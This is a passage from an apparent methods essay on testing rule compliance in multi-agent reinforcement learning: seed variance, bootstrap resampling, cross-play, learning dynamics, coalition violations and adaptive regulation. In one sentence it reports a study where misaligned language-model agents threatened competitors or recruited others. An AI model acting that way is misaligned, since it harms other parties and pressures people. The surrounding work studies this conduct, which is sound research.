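The figures are very different in other environments. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety limits, used 20 seeds per method. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean. It narrowed to about ±40 per cent with three seeds and ±22 per cent with five, then shrank slowly. In two environments, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. In the hardest environments, the interval was still about ±30 per cent with 20 seeds because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

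*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which trained single agents on recorded data, reports average seed variances of 0.0025 to 0.0043 and describes them as small. But they correspond to standard deviations of 5 to 7 percentage points, which would obscure many of the margins that decide whether compliance is an equilibrium.

Seed variance may also differ between cells of the same matrix. In the social dilemmas of Guo and colleagues, selfish agents that shared an orchard earned 67 on average, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. Agents that trained on the group's total reward earned 420, with a standard deviation of 35. This may be because selfish agents can all ruin an orchard in much the same way, whereas agents may limit their harvest in many different ways. In another game, where apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, one arrangement for sharing rewards yielded 1,310 with a standard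 deviation of 410. Guo and colleagues allow for variation between seeds by accepting any arrangement within 5 per cent of the best return, but in the river game that allowance is far smaller than the standard deviation.

Five seeds remain common in multi-agent work. *MAGIC* (2026) uses five and correctly calculates the spread across the five run-level scores. Yasir and colleagues and Tang and colleagues also used five. The number a study needs depends on the seed variance and the size of the gap. A pilot with a few runs per cell gives a first estimate of both.

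With language-model agents, the analyst usually has one set of weights and can't retrain the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the success rates of six such systems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single evaluation runs of the same system. Repeating the evaluation reduces that noise but doesn't show whether the developer's next training run would produce a model that complies.

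### A random run or the best of several

Suppose an analyst trains five defectors against compliant agents. One gains 10 by breaking the rule and the other four each lose 5, so defecting loses 2 on average. Whether compliance passes the deviation test depends on what a player can choose.

An owner who pays for one training run and has to use the result has an expected payoff equal to the average across seeds. For that owner, each strategy is a training method, and training a defector is a bad choice.

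A would-be violator with a simulator can instead train several policies, keep the best one, and go on complying if none of them is profitable. For this player a strategy is a fixed policy. One of the available policies gains 10, so universal compliance has a regret of at least 10. If each new run has a one-in-five chance of producing such a policy, $n$ runs are worth

$$10\,(1-0.8^n)$$

on average, before the cost of training. That is 2 for a single run, 6.7 for five and 8.9 for ten. A single run is therefore worth 2 to someone who can discard a bad result, even though it loses 2 on average for someone who can't.

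Rules usually have to hold against people who can discard bad results, so a study of compliance should report the best run as well as the average. Some recommended statistics would hide the best run. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This makes comparisons between algorithms less sensitive to outliers, but in the example it would drop the one profitable defector and give a loss of 5.

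When each cell is trained separately, however, the analyst can't just take the best run, because each run produces the compliant agents along with the defector. The profitable run may be one in which the compliers happened to learn a weak boycott, and a violator can't choose the compliers' policies. To test whether the gain comes from the defector or the compliers, the analyst can freeze several compliant groups and pair each defector with every group. If the same defector gains against most of the groups, a violator could train and keep it. If every defector gains against one group and loses against the rest, the gain depends on which group the violator meets.

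For a fairer comparison, the analyst should also train as many new compliant policies as defecting ones and compare the best of each. If returns have a standard deviation of 40 apples across seeds, the best of five policies earns about 47 more than the average, whether or not it breaks the quota. Comparing the best of five defectors with an average complier would attribute that gain to breaking the quota.

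### Retesting the chosen run

Picking the run with the best estimated result favors runs that got lucky in evaluation. Suppose all five defectors actually lose 5, and the analyst estimates each loss with a standard error of 10. The best of the five estimates will be a gain of about 6.6 on average. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing and reporting seeds can bias results in this way without the researcher noticing.

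The remedy is to retest the defector's policy on fresh episodes, as for a violation picked from a long list. In this example, the new estimate would average −5. If the defector still gains, the analyst has found a real deviation, no matter how many failures came before it. But the retest doesn't show how often training produces such a policy, because measuring that requires training with new seeds.

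### Resampling seeds as well as episodes

The bootstrap from the previous section resamples episodes, so on its own it treats the trained agents as fixed. To include the variation between seeds when each cell has its own training runs, the analyst resamples at two levels:

1. For each cell with $K$ training runs, draw $K$ runs at random with replacement.
2. For each run drawn, draw $m$ of its episodes with replacement and average their returns.
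3. Average the results over the runs to get a new payoff for the cell.
4. Calculate the margin between complying and defecting, or the regret, in the new matrix.
5. Repeat many times and report the spread.

The second step counts some of the episode noise twice, because each run's recorded average already contains it. This makes the interval slightly too wide when there are few episodes per run. With many episodes per run, the analyst can skip that step and resample only the runs.

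In the example with five defectors, about 26 per cent of resamples contain the profitable run at least twice, which is enough to make defecting profitable on average. Five runs therefore give only weak support even to the claim that defecting loses on average. The bootstrap can also miss rare policies, just as it can miss rare episodes. If one run in 20 yields a profitable defector, there is a 77 per cent chance that five runs will include none. With only one run, every resample contains the same agents, so the interval leaves out seed variance.

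In cross-play, five compliant policies and five defective ones give 25 pairings, but the payoffs are not independent, because a weak compliant policy lowers five of them at once. The analyst should therefore resample policies rather than individual payoffs, drawing five policies of each kind with replacement and rebuilding the whole matrix from their pairings.

### Comparing training methods as strategies

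In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) applied this kind of resampling to 17 methods of producing a policy, three of which were simple hand-written rules. They treated each method as a strategy in a "meta-game", in which a player picks a method and then plays a policy it produced.

The policies played a negotiation game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, the whole pool is worth 10 to each of them, and both get nothing if they never agree. One version allowed up to ten rounds, and deals did not lose value with delay. The other allowed up to 30, but each round had a 12.5 per cent chance of ending the game, and deals lost value with delay.

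Li and Wellman used ten seeds for each method and simulated every pair of policies 20,000 times. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 10, the standard error from episodes was at most about 0.035. They resampled only the seeds. To build each resampled game, they drew ten seeds with replacement for each method and averaged the method's payoffs over them. They then found an equilibrium of that game and calculated how far each method's payoff fell short of the best response to that equilibrium. They did this a million times for each version of the negotiation.

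The same four methods had the lowest regret in both versions. The best combined R-NaD, a self-play method, with search, in which the agent simulates possible continuations before each move. Its regret was 0.002 in the first version and 0.000 in the second. Three of the top four methods used search during play, and adding search improved every learned policy it was tested on.

A method's average payoff over all opponents was less informative than its regret. In the first version, a simpler self-play method with search averaged 6.09, and R-NaD without search averaged 5.98. But the self-play method's regret was 0.48, compared with 0.045 for R-NaD. Some of its high average came from beating weak opponents that nobody would choose in equilibrium. Similarly, a defector may look profitable because the average includes its earnings against badly trained compliers.

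The intervals also show which methods depend heavily on the seed. Li and Wellman tested two ways of using PSRO, which repeatedly trains best responses and adds them to the game. One played the final equilibrium mixture and the other played only the last best responses. The two methods had almost identical regret in the first version of the negotiation. In the second, the mixture had a regret of 0.49 ± 0.06, while the last best responses had 0.91 ± 0.21, the widest interval of any method.

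For a compliance study, the two methods could be training under the rule and training without it. The analyst would report the share of resampled games in which universal compliance is an equilibrium, along with the spread of the margin. The framework treats a method as an even mixture over its seeds, so this result applies to players who must accept a random run. To allow for violators who keep the best run, the analyst can enter every trained policy as a separate strategy. With two players and ten seeds per method, this gives 20 strategies and 210 distinct profiles, and requires no further training.

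### When separately trained agents meet

A further difficulty with cross-play between seeds is that policies may work well with their own training partners but fail with others. In Forkel and colleagues' three-action game, if a pair that has settled on the first action swaps partners with a pair that has settled on the second, everyone's payoff drops from 2 to −2. In a large population split evenly between the two conventions, the average payoff is 0, which is less than the 1 agents would get by always choosing the third action.

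Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, measured the problem in a cooperative cooking game. They trained ten pairs of agents with different seeds for each kitchen layout and simulated 500 episodes for every pairing:

| Kitchen layout | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 |
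| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 |

Conflicting conventions explain only part of this. An unfamiliar partner may also move a little differently and create situations the agent never saw in training. Gessler and colleagues collected such situations from mixed pairs and used them as starting points for training, though each agent still trained only with its own partner. The gap fell from 61 to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit.

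In a compliance matrix, this effect can look like a reward or a penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose two boats that trained together under a quota have learned to fish on opposite sides of the lake, and each lands 10 tons. Compliant boats from different runs sometimes choose the same side and land 7 tons each. A defector from another run lands 9 tons beside a compliant boat. Defecting therefore appears to lose 1 ton when compared with the pair that trained together, but to gain 2 tons when compared with the pair from different runs.

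A newcomer deciding whether to comply should compare 9 with 7, because it will be a stranger either way. Both figures are for strangers, so neither applies to a boat that already knows its partner. In that case, the analyst should freeze the partner and train a defector against it, so that the defector can learn which side the partner uses.

Forkel and colleagues suggest giving agents a larger bonus for keeping their actions random, so that training depends less on the seed. They prove that, in an idealised form of training for cooperative games, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from every starting point. In the card game Hanabi, a bonus well above the usual size made separately trained agents almost perfectly compatible. But in another game, Yokai, a bonus large enough to make agents from every seed compatible produced very poor policies. Changing the bonus also changes the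 strategy under test, so the result applies only to agents trained with the same bonus.

Different developers will also write different code, which could add variation that seeds don't capture. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. They built 22 implementations with different network designs and settings, trained eight seeds of each, and dropped the 11 implementations that played poorly even with their own partners. In Yokai, pairs of policies averaged 4.89 when they came from different seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 when they came from different implementations, a difference well within the margin of error.

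In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were clearly weaker than the rest. If every seed plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings, so treating the pairings as independent would give an interval that is too narrow. Wolski and colleagues avoided this by using each seed in only one pairing per implementation when they estimated the error. Their result supports using seeds as a stand-in for different developers, but only for one game and one training method. Differences in code could matter more under ordinary self-play, which does nothing to discourage arbitrary conventions.

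## Do agents stay compliant if they keep learning?

Most of the payoffs discussed so far come from policies that had stopped learning. Deployed agents may keep learning, and then the deviation test isn't enough to show that they will stay compliant. Whether universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium depends only on the payoffs at that profile and at the profiles where a single agent deviates. Whether agents stay there, or return after a disturbance, also depends on how fast they learn, from what experience, and with how much random exploration. The same equilibrium can therefore be stable under one learning rule and unstable under another.

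### An equilibrium that learners circle

In the inspection game, one group decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to inspect. In an invented example, a boat gains 2 tons by breaking its quota but loses 8 tons if an inspector visits. The inspector loses 1 point for each visit and gains 5 for catching a violator. If a share $x$ of boats break the quota and inspectors visit a share $y$, then on average breaking the quota gains a boat $2-8y$ tons and a visit gains the inspector $5x-1$ points. The only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior, is $x=1/5$ and $y=1/4$.

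*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the equilibrium inspection rate as the gain from a violation divided by the penalty. Doubling the penalty would therefore halve inspections but leave violations at 20 per cent, because the violation rate depends only on the inspectors' payoffs.

Now let both groups adapt by replicator dynamics, in continuous time:

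$$\dot x=x(1-x)(2-8y),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)(5x-1).$$

Suppose 20 per cent of boats break the quota and inspectors visit half of all boats. Breaking the quota is unprofitable, so violations fall, eventually to about 3 per cent. Inspectors now catch almost nobody, so they cut their visits to about 8 per cent of boats. Breaking the quota becomes profitable again, and violations climb to about 51 per cent before inspections increase and bring them down. This cycle repeats forever. Violations average exactly 20 per cent over a cycle, so the equilibrium correctly forecasts the average, but anyone who relied on it would be unprepared for the peaks, when half the fleet breaks the quota.

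Real learners move in finite steps, and the loop widens when they use the step-by-step update that served earlier as a solver. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three learning models that all approach replicator dynamics as their steps shrink. With finite steps, the models showed drastically different behaviour, including chaos, even in symmetric games with two players and two strategies.

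Cooperation among reinforcement learners can also oscillate. In *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* (2019), cooperation in a large population stayed for a while near the level that ordinary evolutionary dynamics predict, then rose quickly and fell back. The swings grew larger and slower when agents gave more weight to future rewards, and smaller when they learned faster.

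Compliance is much more stable when it is a strict equilibrium. If complying beats every violation by a clear margin when everyone else complies, it also beats every violation when nearly everyone complies, so replicator dynamics return to universal compliance after a small disturbance. Cycling is mainly a danger when the equilibrium mixes compliance and defection, as many equilibria in the network-routing study did.

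### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no "uncoupled" learning rule always reaches equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on its own payoff function and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Agents that learn independently from their own rewards follow uncoupled rules.

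One of their two proofs uses a game in which three players stand in a circle. Each picks one of two options and earns 1 by mismatching the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise evenly. Suppose player 1 drifts to playing one option 51 per cent of the time while the others stay at 50. A small change to player 3's payoffs would make these probabilities the only equilibrium, so a rule that converges in both games must keep player 1 at 51 per cent in the changed game. But player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 51 per cent in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects their own drift. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal. This means its eigenvalues sum to zero, so they can't all have the negative real parts that stability requires.

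The theorem assumes smooth, deterministic adjustment in continuous time, and it rules out only a single rule that works for every game in a family. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in some families, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by discarding dominated strategies. The boycott matrix of Sun and colleagues is in the second family, if the gap of 5.3 apples is real.

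Randomness and memory also help players reach an equilibrium. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually, if there is one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that players following even a simple rule can reach a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the many-player games that have one.

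Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the requirement that players be uncoupled. They found a game for two players with three strategies each in which no rule converges to the equilibria from every starting point, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. Their assumptions are:

- The next profile depends continuously on the current one, with no randomness.
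- Players never move away from a Nash equilibrium.
- Convergence means that some continuous measure of distance from equilibrium falls at every other profile, and is constant across equilibria that are connected to one another.

The equilibria of their game form a closed loop, a numerical coincidence that almost any small change to the payoffs would destroy. In games without such coincidences, agents can converge by picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But the equilibrium has to be calculated first, and no known algorithm does that efficiently in general. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe a second family of convergent rules that is also intractable. They conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps converges in every game, unless equilibria are easy to compute.

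*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, shows that learning can fail to converge even to approximate equilibria, for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The result holds for a whole range of games and doesn't depend on a coincidence in the payoffs, but it assumes that players stop changing their strategies at every approximate equilibrium.

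None of these theorems implies that compliance is unstable in any particular game. They rule out the general argument that agents who keep learning will eventually reach equilibrium. Agents trained with random exploration fall outside the strict assumptions of both the 2003 and the 2023 theorem, so whether they stay compliant has to be measured.

### How incentives changed during training

The 2017 study by Perolat and colleagues shows how much incentives can change as agents learn. Agents collect apples on a shared map in episodes of 1,000 steps, each learning independently by deep Q-learning. At each step, a missing apple has a 10 per cent chance of regrowing if more than four apples remain nearby, a 1 per cent chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. Agents can also tag one another with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps. Tagging earns nothing directly and takes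 time away from harvesting.

For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, so agents found no benefit in tagging and learned not to do it. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map in each episode, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, agents learned that tagging a rival left more apples for themselves. As tagging spread, fewer agents harvested at any one time, the apples recovered, and total harvests rose slightly above their original level.

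Perolat and colleagues measured the incentives at several points in training. They treated tagging other agents with the beam and not tagging as two strategies, simulated groups with different numbers of each, and drew a Schelling diagram from the average returns. After 500 episodes, if one agent switched from tagging to not tagging, everyone else's return fell. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had stopped tagging, another switch raised the remaining taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. By then, an agent earned more by tagging, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to tag. The average return was highest with seven non-taggers.

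The experiment had no rule against tagging, but suppose there had been one that nobody enforced. An observer at episode 900 would have seen nearly perfect compliance, and by episode 3,000 breaking the rule was the dominant strategy. The environment was the same throughout. What changed was how well agents could harvest and aim, and the resulting scarcity made it worthwhile to remove a rival. A payoff matrix taken at one checkpoint describes the policies at that checkpoint. (The ban might also have been a bad rule. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently used up the apples before the episode ended.)

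They also gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It used the beam to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably, and collected more apples than the other eleven. This compares the agent with its neighbours, not with what it would have earned without using the beam, so it isn't a deviation test.

The boycott matrix also has a checkpoint problem. In the group where all ten agents complied, the detector had nobody to flag, so the agents had no chance to learn to boycott. The agents that made defecting unprofitable were a different group, which had trained beside a defector from the start. If a member of the first group began to defect, it might at first gather about as much as an unboycotted defector, which is more than it would get by complying. An agent that learns from recent rewards would then tend to keep defecting until the others learned to stop it.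 After defection died out, the others could slowly lose that skill, which could lead to a cycle like the one between boats and inspectors.

### Letting training continue

The simplest way to test this is again to train a single deviator against frozen policies, but to start it from its own compliant policy. If the deviator finds a profitable violation, universal compliance was not an equilibrium. If it stays compliant, it may just have stopped exploring, since training programs usually reduce random actions over time. The analyst should therefore restore a high level of exploration and train some deviators from scratch.

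Resuming training for all the agents tests whether compliance is stable. If violations spread, compliance isn't stable under that learning algorithm, even if the single agent found nothing to gain by violating. If they don't spread, compliance has been shown to be stable only for the length of the run. In the game Perolat and colleagues studied, the important changes came after episode 900, so a run that ended there would have missed them.

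Sun and colleagues ran neither test. The nearest example is the stag hunt of Yasir and colleagues, whose agents kept hunting together when training continued under the normal rewards. This is evidence that the better equilibrium was stable for those learners, but they weren't obeying a rule by hunting together.

Making a few agents defect permanently shows how many defectors it takes before the others stop complying. In the ten-boat lake described earlier, universal compliance is a strict equilibrium. If two boats defect permanently, each of the others still has seven compliant neighbours and earns 10 tons by complying, compared with 9 by defecting. With three permanent defectors, complying earns 9 and defecting earns 11, so the remaining boats begin to defect as well. The deviation test can't distinguish this lake from one where a single permanent defector would be enough to make the others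 defect.

The outcome also depends on how long the first three boats keep defecting. If they go back to complying when only one other boat has followed them, that boat does the same. If they wait until everyone else has switched, seven boats are still defecting, and the three soon have reason to join them again.

Several studies have put unsustainable harvesters among trained agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a suite of test environments, including a shared orchard where two visitors that over-harvest join 14 trained agents. A harder version has six visitors and ten trained agents. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) added two over-harvesting bots that the trained agents had not met before to the same kind of orchard, and varied when the bots arrived and how long they stayed. In *Evaluating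 Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of humans and groups of language-model agents shared an orchard with a persistent over-harvester while one to three shocks each destroyed a large share of the apples. These tests measure whether the group's welfare holds up or recovers. A group can do badly because the visitors ate the apples, even if no original member changed its behaviour, so a test of compliance should record the original members' violations separately.

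An analyst can look for the threshold at which compliance starts to spread by varying the initial share of compliant agents and letting all the agents learn. If a group that starts half compliant ends up defecting, then learning does not lead to compliance from every starting point. Sun and colleagues assumed that at least 80 per cent of agents complied, and Ye and Steinhardt used an even split, so neither study located the threshold. Ye and Steinhardt's language models adapted only within a 15-round simulation, by reading their actions and feedback from the five most recent rounds. Their weights never changed, and 15 rounds gives compliance little time to erode.

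The analyst should also resume training after adding detection errors, then measure the miss rate again, because learning can raise it. If a detector misses 10 per cent of violations overall but every violation in one corner of the map, a learner can move its violations to that corner. The boycott matrix does not reveal this risk at a 10 per cent miss rate, because a lone defector gains there only if it escapes more than about half the time.

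### Violations that take two

Even a perfect deviation test covers only deviations by one player at a time. Suppose three fishers share a lake, and convicting one of breaking the quota takes two witnesses. Each lands 10 tons if all comply. A fisher who breaks the quota alone lands 13 tons but forfeits 5 when the other two report it, which leaves 8, so universal compliance is a strict Nash equilibrium. If two fishers break the quota together, only one witness remains and neither is convicted. They land 12 tons each, and the third lands 5. The third then does better by joining them, and all three end up with 6 tons each.

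In 1959, the game theorist Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as a profile from which no group of players, of any size, can change strategies together so that every member gains. Universal compliance in the three-boat lake is not a strong equilibrium because two boats can both gain by defecting together. Universal defection is not one either, because all three boats would gain by switching to compliance together. No pure profile in that game is a strong equilibrium. This is common, and it is one reason analysts rarely require strong equilibrium.

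Compliance sometimes passes this test easily. In the ten-boat lake, the 12 tons that each boat lands under universal compliance is the highest payoff in the table, so no group could make all its members better off by defecting. Unlike the Nash test, this check requires the whole table. In the boycott matrix, the two free agents earn less by defecting together than by complying together, but without the boycott they would gain by defecting together. Sun and colleagues didn't test larger groups.

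Joint changes are a realistic concern for software, because a developer that installs one updated policy in five boats changes five players' strategies at once. Agents that can talk may also coordinate. Ye and Steinhardt saw rare cases in which misaligned agents threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to file reports. To search for a joint violation, an analyst can freeze the other agents, train two deviators on the sum of their rewards, and check that each of them gains. *Melting Pot* includes a related test in which every agent acts the same way, which exposes greedy behaviour that is harmless when one agent does it but ruinous when all of them do.

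### Rules that respond to behaviour

Regulators learn too, and a rule that changes in response to violations changes the payoffs. He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated markets of 80 firms under a legal limit on risky conduct. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from exceeding the required standard to open non-compliance, and learns by Q-learning from its profits after costs and expected penalties. Firms also copy profitable competitors. He compared five kinds of regulation, with 30 training seeds each, and averaged the outcomes over the last 30 per cent of 240 periods:

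| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Consumer harm | Rule changes (index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, fixed | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, adaptive | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Set by a learning regulator | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Adaptive, designed against gaming | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 | 0.200 |

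The adaptive regulator adjusts the limit and the audit rate when it observes more harm or more firms close to the limit. This reduced violations and harm but had no clear effect on the number of firms just inside the limit, many of which moved when the limit did. The design against gaming adds random variation to the audits and a check on actual harm, without raising the expected number of audits. Most of its benefit came from the check on harm. Removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179.

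Which regime looks best depends on the outcome measured. The learning regulator had the fewest violations, but changed its rules far more than any other. The vague, fixed rule had the lowest harm, slightly below the design against gaming. A firm just inside the limit counts as compliant in a Nash test, so a regime could pass that test even if most firms were that close to the limit.

With 30 matched seeds, chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the main effects. The modelling assumptions are a bigger worry. In He's model, the costs and harms of each strategy were chosen by hand, and "machine-readable" combines several changes, including faster adjustment by firms and more copying. Under vague rules, 36.7 per cent of firms sat just inside the limit. This rose to 37.6 per cent when He made only the regulator's measurements more precise, and to 41.3 per cent with all the changes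 together. Most of the effect therefore comes from the other changes.

He says the anti-gaming design changes the equilibrium, but the simulation doesn't test whether a firm would gain by deviating, and an average over the last periods of learning may not be an equilibrium. An analyst would test this by holding the policies of 79 firms fixed, training the remaining one, and letting the regulator respond. One firm in 80 barely affects the market averages that the regulator watches, so it could break the rule without causing the regulator to tighten it. In a market of three firms, the same violation might lead the regulator to lower the limit for everyone, including the violator. Under adaptive rules, whether compliance is an equilibrium can therefore depend on the number of firms, even if the penalties and the audit rate are the same.
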